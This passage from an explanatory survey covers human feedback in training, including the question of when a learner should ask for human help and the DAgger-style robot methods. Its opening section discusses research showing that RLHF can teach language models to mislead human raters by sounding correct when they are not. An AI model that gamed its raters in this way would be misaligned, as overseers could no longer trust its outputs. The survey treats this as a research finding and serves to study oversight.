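In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short during training that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given any of the text. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers, so training could only teach the language model to sound right.

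When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one version of the experiment this way and didn't repeat the part with human raters. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but this flaw was milder and may explain less of that result.

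So the figures are poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading systems. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The human results are still a valid measurement of how people judged these particular outputs.

According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, since human judges often can't see everything either. That is a fair point, because a rater with three minutes to judge a text that takes 15 minutes to read is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw it. Feedback from such a rater can teach a learner to be persuasive, while a judge who can check the answer rewards accuracy. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own data when they rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

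### Help from AI

More time or more expert raters would help, but both are expensive. A second AI system could also assist the rater. Wen and colleagues list forms of assistance including written critiques, debates between two models, splitting a task into smaller parts, and generating test cases. They noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tried these on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here. Their own raters worked without such help. Both the models that could assist raters and the models being trained have since become much stronger, so tests on older systems may not predict how well assistance would work now.

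A test case that a program fails helps a rater who can't tell whether the program is correct, because they only have to judge whether one output is wrong. A critique that merely asserts that the program is faulty helps less, because the rater still has to decide whether to believe the model that wrote the program or the one that wrote the critique, and has more to read.

A fair test would train a learner on feedback from assisted raters, then measure the raters' errors on the learner's new outputs, because the learner may learn to make mistakes that neither the raters nor the assistant catch. The test would have to count both wrong outputs that raters accept and correct outputs that they reject, because an assistant that objected to everything could eliminate the first kind of error and still be useless.

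## When to ask for human attention

Even a question that people can answer well takes up their attention. Someone who stops to help one robot gets less of their own work done and can't help another robot in the meantime. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) use the term active learning for methods in which the learner chooses what to ask its teacher. But most interactive systems leave the timing to the teacher. Of 22 systems that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi classify, 16 wait for feedback, five ask for it and one does both.

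### The value of asking

A learner should ask when the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that it will make an error without help, C the cost of that error, s the probability that a person prevents it, and c the cost of the query. Asking is worthwhile if

p · s · C > c, or equivalently p > c / (s · C).

If an error carries a penalty of 10, a query carries a penalty of 1, and a person prevents the error 90% of the time when asked, the learner should ask when the chance of error is above 1/9, or about 11%. If constant interruptions cut the person's success rate to 50% and double the penalty for each query, the threshold rises to 2/5, or 40%.

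| Chance of error | Net gain from asking a fresh person | Net gain from asking an overloaded person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.55 | −1.75 |
| 20% | +0.80 | −1.00 |
| 60% | +4.40 | +1.00 |

A learner that doesn't account for the effect of its interruptions will keep using the 11% threshold. It will ask whenever the chance of error is between 11% and 40%, even though asking in that range does more harm than good. The extra queries also keep the person overloaded.

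A query can also make the next one less useful, so measuring the person's current success rate isn't enough to fix this. Suppose a learner asks a fresh person about a case with a 15% chance of error, for a net gain of 0.35. If this lowers the person's success rate from 90% to 70% on the next case, which has an 80% chance of error, the learner loses 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 on that case. The learner should include that later loss when it decides whether to make the first query, much as the HeartSteps app uses a dosage variable to account for the later effects of a prompt.

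An answer can also prevent more than one error. At a 5% chance of error, asking a fresh person isn't worthwhile for a single case. But if the answer teaches the learner to avoid the same error in ten later cases, it reduces the expected loss by another 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5. So a learner should usually ask more at the start of training than it would under the simple rule.

The learner also has to estimate p. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) uses the entropy of the learner's policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly over many actions. The learner asks when the entropy passes a threshold that the designer finds by trial and error. The method worked even with imperfect experts, but these were simulated, and their accuracy didn't depend on how often the learner asked. Entropy also measures hesitation rather than danger,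 so it can be high when the learner is choosing between two equally good actions and low when the learner is confident but wrong.

### The cost of switching

Much of the research on timing comes from robots that learn by imitation. The robot tries to copy its teacher's actions, and the teacher takes over when it struggles. In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), *LazyDAgger*, the burden on the teacher is

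B = L · (number of switches) + (number of actions the teacher performs),

where L is the time that one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover involves two switches, one in each direction. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the teacher performs 20 actions either way.

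An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the teacher's by more than a set limit. If so, the teacher takes over until the predicted difference drops below that limit. Control can therefore pass back and forth every few actions. Using separate limits for taking over and handing back control would reduce this switching, just as thermostats often turn the heat on a little below the target temperature and off a little above it.

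LazyDAgger uses two limits in the same way. The robot requests help when the predicted difference between its action and the teacher's is large, and takes control back only when the difference is much smaller. While the teacher is in control, the robot can compare its proposed action with the teacher's real one, so it doesn't need the prediction. During training, the system also adds small random errors to the teacher's actions so the robot sees how to recover from nearby positions.

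On three simulated walking tasks with a trained program as the teacher, LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. In the cloth trials, a person helped a robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The robot had already finished learning, so these trials tested only the timing of help.

| Method | Successes in 10 trials | Switches | Teacher's actions | Burden if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
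| No help | 0 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 299 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 148 |

LazyDAgger required more human actions than SafeDAgger, but its total burden was lower whenever a switch took longer than 0.28 actions. On two of the simulated walking tasks, though, that threshold was 4.3 and 7.6 actions. Someone already sitting at the controls might switch faster than that and find SafeDAgger less work on those tasks.

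### A budget of requests

Few people could say what an interruption costs them, but they may know how often they are willing to help. In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), *ThriftyDAgger*, the user sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps, and the robot works out its own thresholds:

1. It measures novelty by the disagreement among five copies of its policy, each trained on a different random sample of the teacher's actions.
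2. It estimates risk as 1 minus its chance of completing the task from where it is.
3. With a 1% budget, it requests help if novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the situations it has met so far.
4. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to the teacher's and its risk is below the median.
5. After each attempt at the task, it retrains on the teacher's actions and recalculates the thresholds.

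Risk catches cases that novelty misses. Lowering a ring over a peg may be entirely familiar to the robot and still go wrong often.

A simulated robot learned this ring task with help from a person at a keyboard. When the robot had requested the help, it later succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 when the person had decided when to step in. Removing either trigger reduced the successes from 73 to 49. The budget limits the number of requests but not how long each intervention lasts. ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests and used about 4,150 human actions during training, while the person who chose the timing intervened 124 times and performed about 1,700 actions. The robot's better performance may be due as much to the additional teaching as to the timing.

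A fixed budget also doesn't depend on how much help the robot needs. If 30% of situations are dangerous, a robot that can ask for help in only 1% of situations will have to handle most of the dangerous ones without help. Once it has mastered the task, it will still ask about the least familiar 1%. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary over time, for instance by being lower at night, when fewer people are available.

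### Do people prefer to choose the moment?

The same researchers tested four methods on ten people, aged 18 to 37, who each looked after three simulated robots. With three of the methods, a chime announced each request, and participants played a card-matching game between requests. With the fourth, HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and stepped in when they saw fit, which left no time for the game.

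| Method | Who chose the timing | Takeovers | Robots' successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

LazyDAgger's robots did as well as those that people watched continuously, and people had time for the card game. Participants reported more mental load and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and SafeDAgger interrupted them too often for them to make progress in the game.

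So these people did not find controlling the timing easier when it required constant watching. The study doesn't show that they would dislike the choice itself. Someone with a single robot and nothing else to do might prefer to control the timing, and a system could let busy people postpone a request.

Sessions with robot-timed help lasted about ten minutes, so SafeDAgger interrupted people about every 28 seconds, LazyDAgger every 61 and ThriftyDAgger every 79. These intervals don't establish that people tolerate one request a minute, because the sessions were short and the methods also differed in what they requested help with. Participants felt that SafeDAgger kept requesting help in very similar situations. Finding a tolerable rate would require varying only the rate, over hours or days.

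### Few people, many robots

When several robots need help at once, a request that is worthwhile on its own may still have to wait. Suppose one robot has a 30% chance of an error and another has a 60% chance. Both are above the 11% threshold, but if only one person is free, they should help the second robot first, other things being equal.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors. All the robots share one policy, so a lesson given to one improves them all. At every step, the system scores each robot's need for help and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays for at least five steps to prevent constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

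In the best-performing version, supervisors first help robots that have fallen over or dropped something, because these can do nothing until someone resets them. Robots that are unsure what to do come next, followed by those at risk of getting stuck. At the start, however, the system leaves stuck robots idle and has the supervisors teach a smaller number of working ones. A robot with a poor policy would soon fail again after a reset, whereas teaching one robot benefits the whole fleet.

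Hoque and colleagues measured the return on human effort:

(supervisors / robots) × successes / (1 + hours of help),

with "hours" standing here for units of a hundred time steps. By this measure, their method did up to 8.8 times as well as the alternatives. A ratio can reward doing very little, though. A fleet with 10 successes from one unit of help scores the same as one with 1,005 successes from 200 units, and most companies would rather have the second.

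The ten supervisors were trained programs, which don't tire. The model also assumes that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and move between robots without delay, so it leaves out the burden of switching that LazyDAgger was built to reduce. When two real people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the new method still did best, but by a small margin. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The robots then become uncertain about which push to copy and ask for help they don't need.

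### Human effort in real-robot training

Imitation limits a robot to roughly what its teacher can do. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, uses interventions in reinforcement learning instead. Training a skill takes three steps:

1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect images of success and failure. A program learns from these to recognise success, which provides the reward.
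2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over with a special mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. The robot learns from its own attempts and from the person's corrections.

Most skills, such as inserting a memory card into a computer, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The robot succeeded in every test trial of every skill, while robots that learned by imitation succeeded in about half. The person intervened less and less, until the robot needed no help.

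Corrections mattered more than additional demonstrations on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. But even without corrections, it learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that finish the task for the robot, because early in training these make it overestimate its chances of success.

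The person's effort includes watching as well as intervening. In a two-hour session with interventions on 30% of steps, the person controls the robot for 36 minutes but has to watch for the full two hours. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) argues that researchers should report the burden on people separately from the number of samples. Making 100 comparisons is a greater burden on a patient in rehabilitation than running 10,000 simulated episodes, even though it produces fewer samples.

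Later systems use interventions in different ways. *ConRFT* (2025) applies human-guided reinforcement learning to large pretrained robot models. *Res-HIL* (2026) keeps a pretrained policy fixed and learns only small corrections to it, using the timing of interventions as part of the reward. *GAINS* (2026) drops the assumption that interventions are reliable, because real ones are often late or inconsistent.

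Other researchers try to replace the person's help. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three situations in which HIL-SERL needs a person: the arm hovers around one spot, it keeps moving away from the object because its estimates of the value of its actions are wrong, or it is about to hit an obstacle. The paper's system, AutoSERL, handles these automatically using one recorded demonstration.

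*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward each time a human intervenes. This resembles the value-of-asking rule, but the penalty stays the same throughout a session. The system monitors the robot's estimated chance of success. If this estimate stops rising for a while, a second policy steers the robot towards a promising position from an earlier attempt. Across five tasks, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%.

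*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) adds a scheduler that learns to choose what controls the robot: its own policy, a controller that steers it back to a demonstrated path, or a program with task-specific instructions such as "open the gripper and try again". Using the controller or the program carries a small penalty. The scheduler also regularly makes the robot work without their help, because otherwise their success could hide that the robot no longer needs them.

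| Method | Average success on five tasks | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Training with UniIntervene++ took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. A person controlled the robot for about half a minute per hour of training, compared with 32 minutes for HIL-SERL. The robot still had help on 56% of steps, nearly all from the automatic helpers. Lin and colleagues tried two tasks without the task-specific program, and UniIntervene++ failed completely on both. Some of the human effort has therefore moved from training to preparation, and a person still has to be ready to stop the robot if it does something unsafe.

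The exact reduction in human control is uncertain because the amount of control depends on the operator and the set-up as well as the method. The two papers share several researchers and both tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard with the same model of robot arm, but people controlled the robot for 30.5% of steps in one and 63.1% in the other.

### AI feedback in place of human labels

Developers of language models similarly replace human raters with AI judges. The judge, usually another language model, reads a prompt, two answers and some written criteria, and picks the better answer. Its choices then train the reward model in place of human comparisons, or its scores serve directly as rewards. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI judge compared answers for harmlessness while people still compared them for helpfulness. AI judges have since become common in training.

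AI judges remove most of the reading and choosing that human raters would otherwise do. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, which would take 2,750 hours at five minutes per ranking. An AI judge is far faster and doesn't get tired or bored.

Asking an AI judge costs almost nothing, so under the simple rule a learner should ask it about everything. But that rule assumes that help never does harm. Suppose the judge fixes 90% of the learner's errors but also spoils 10% of the answers that were right. Even if its advice is free, asking pays only when

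0.9 · p > 0.1 · (1 − p),

which means when the learner's chance of error is above 10%. As the learner improves, the same judge can go from helpful to harmful.

People still have to write the criteria, choose the prompts and decide whether the judge's choices are acceptable. The judge has also usually learned from human judgements. If it was trained on many raters' comparisons, it may be more consistent than any one of them, but it will probably inherit any bias they share, such as a preference for long answers.

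An AI judge can also miss the same errors as a human rater, like the reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which was never given the texts in question. It is more reliable when it can check the result, for example by running a program. The robots had a similar advantage, because a machine could detect whether the plug was in the socket.

For matters of taste, people remain the only source of the right answer, and their tastes change. If users start to prefer shorter answers in June, an automated judge using criteria from March will keep rewarding long ones. The judge's consistency fits the standard model of a fixed teacher, but it also means the change takes longer to notice. Someone has to keep collecting new human judgements to detect it.

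The value-of-asking rule suggests directing this human attention to cases where the judge is likely to be wrong. But if the judge flags only cases where its confidence is low, people will miss its confident mistakes, so they should also check some cases at random. Suppose they recheck 400 random comparisons and disagree with the judge on 15%. The true rate of disagreement is then probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. Some of this disagreement arises because people are inconsistent. If they give different answers to 10% of repeated questions, the judge differs from their usual answers about 11% of the time.
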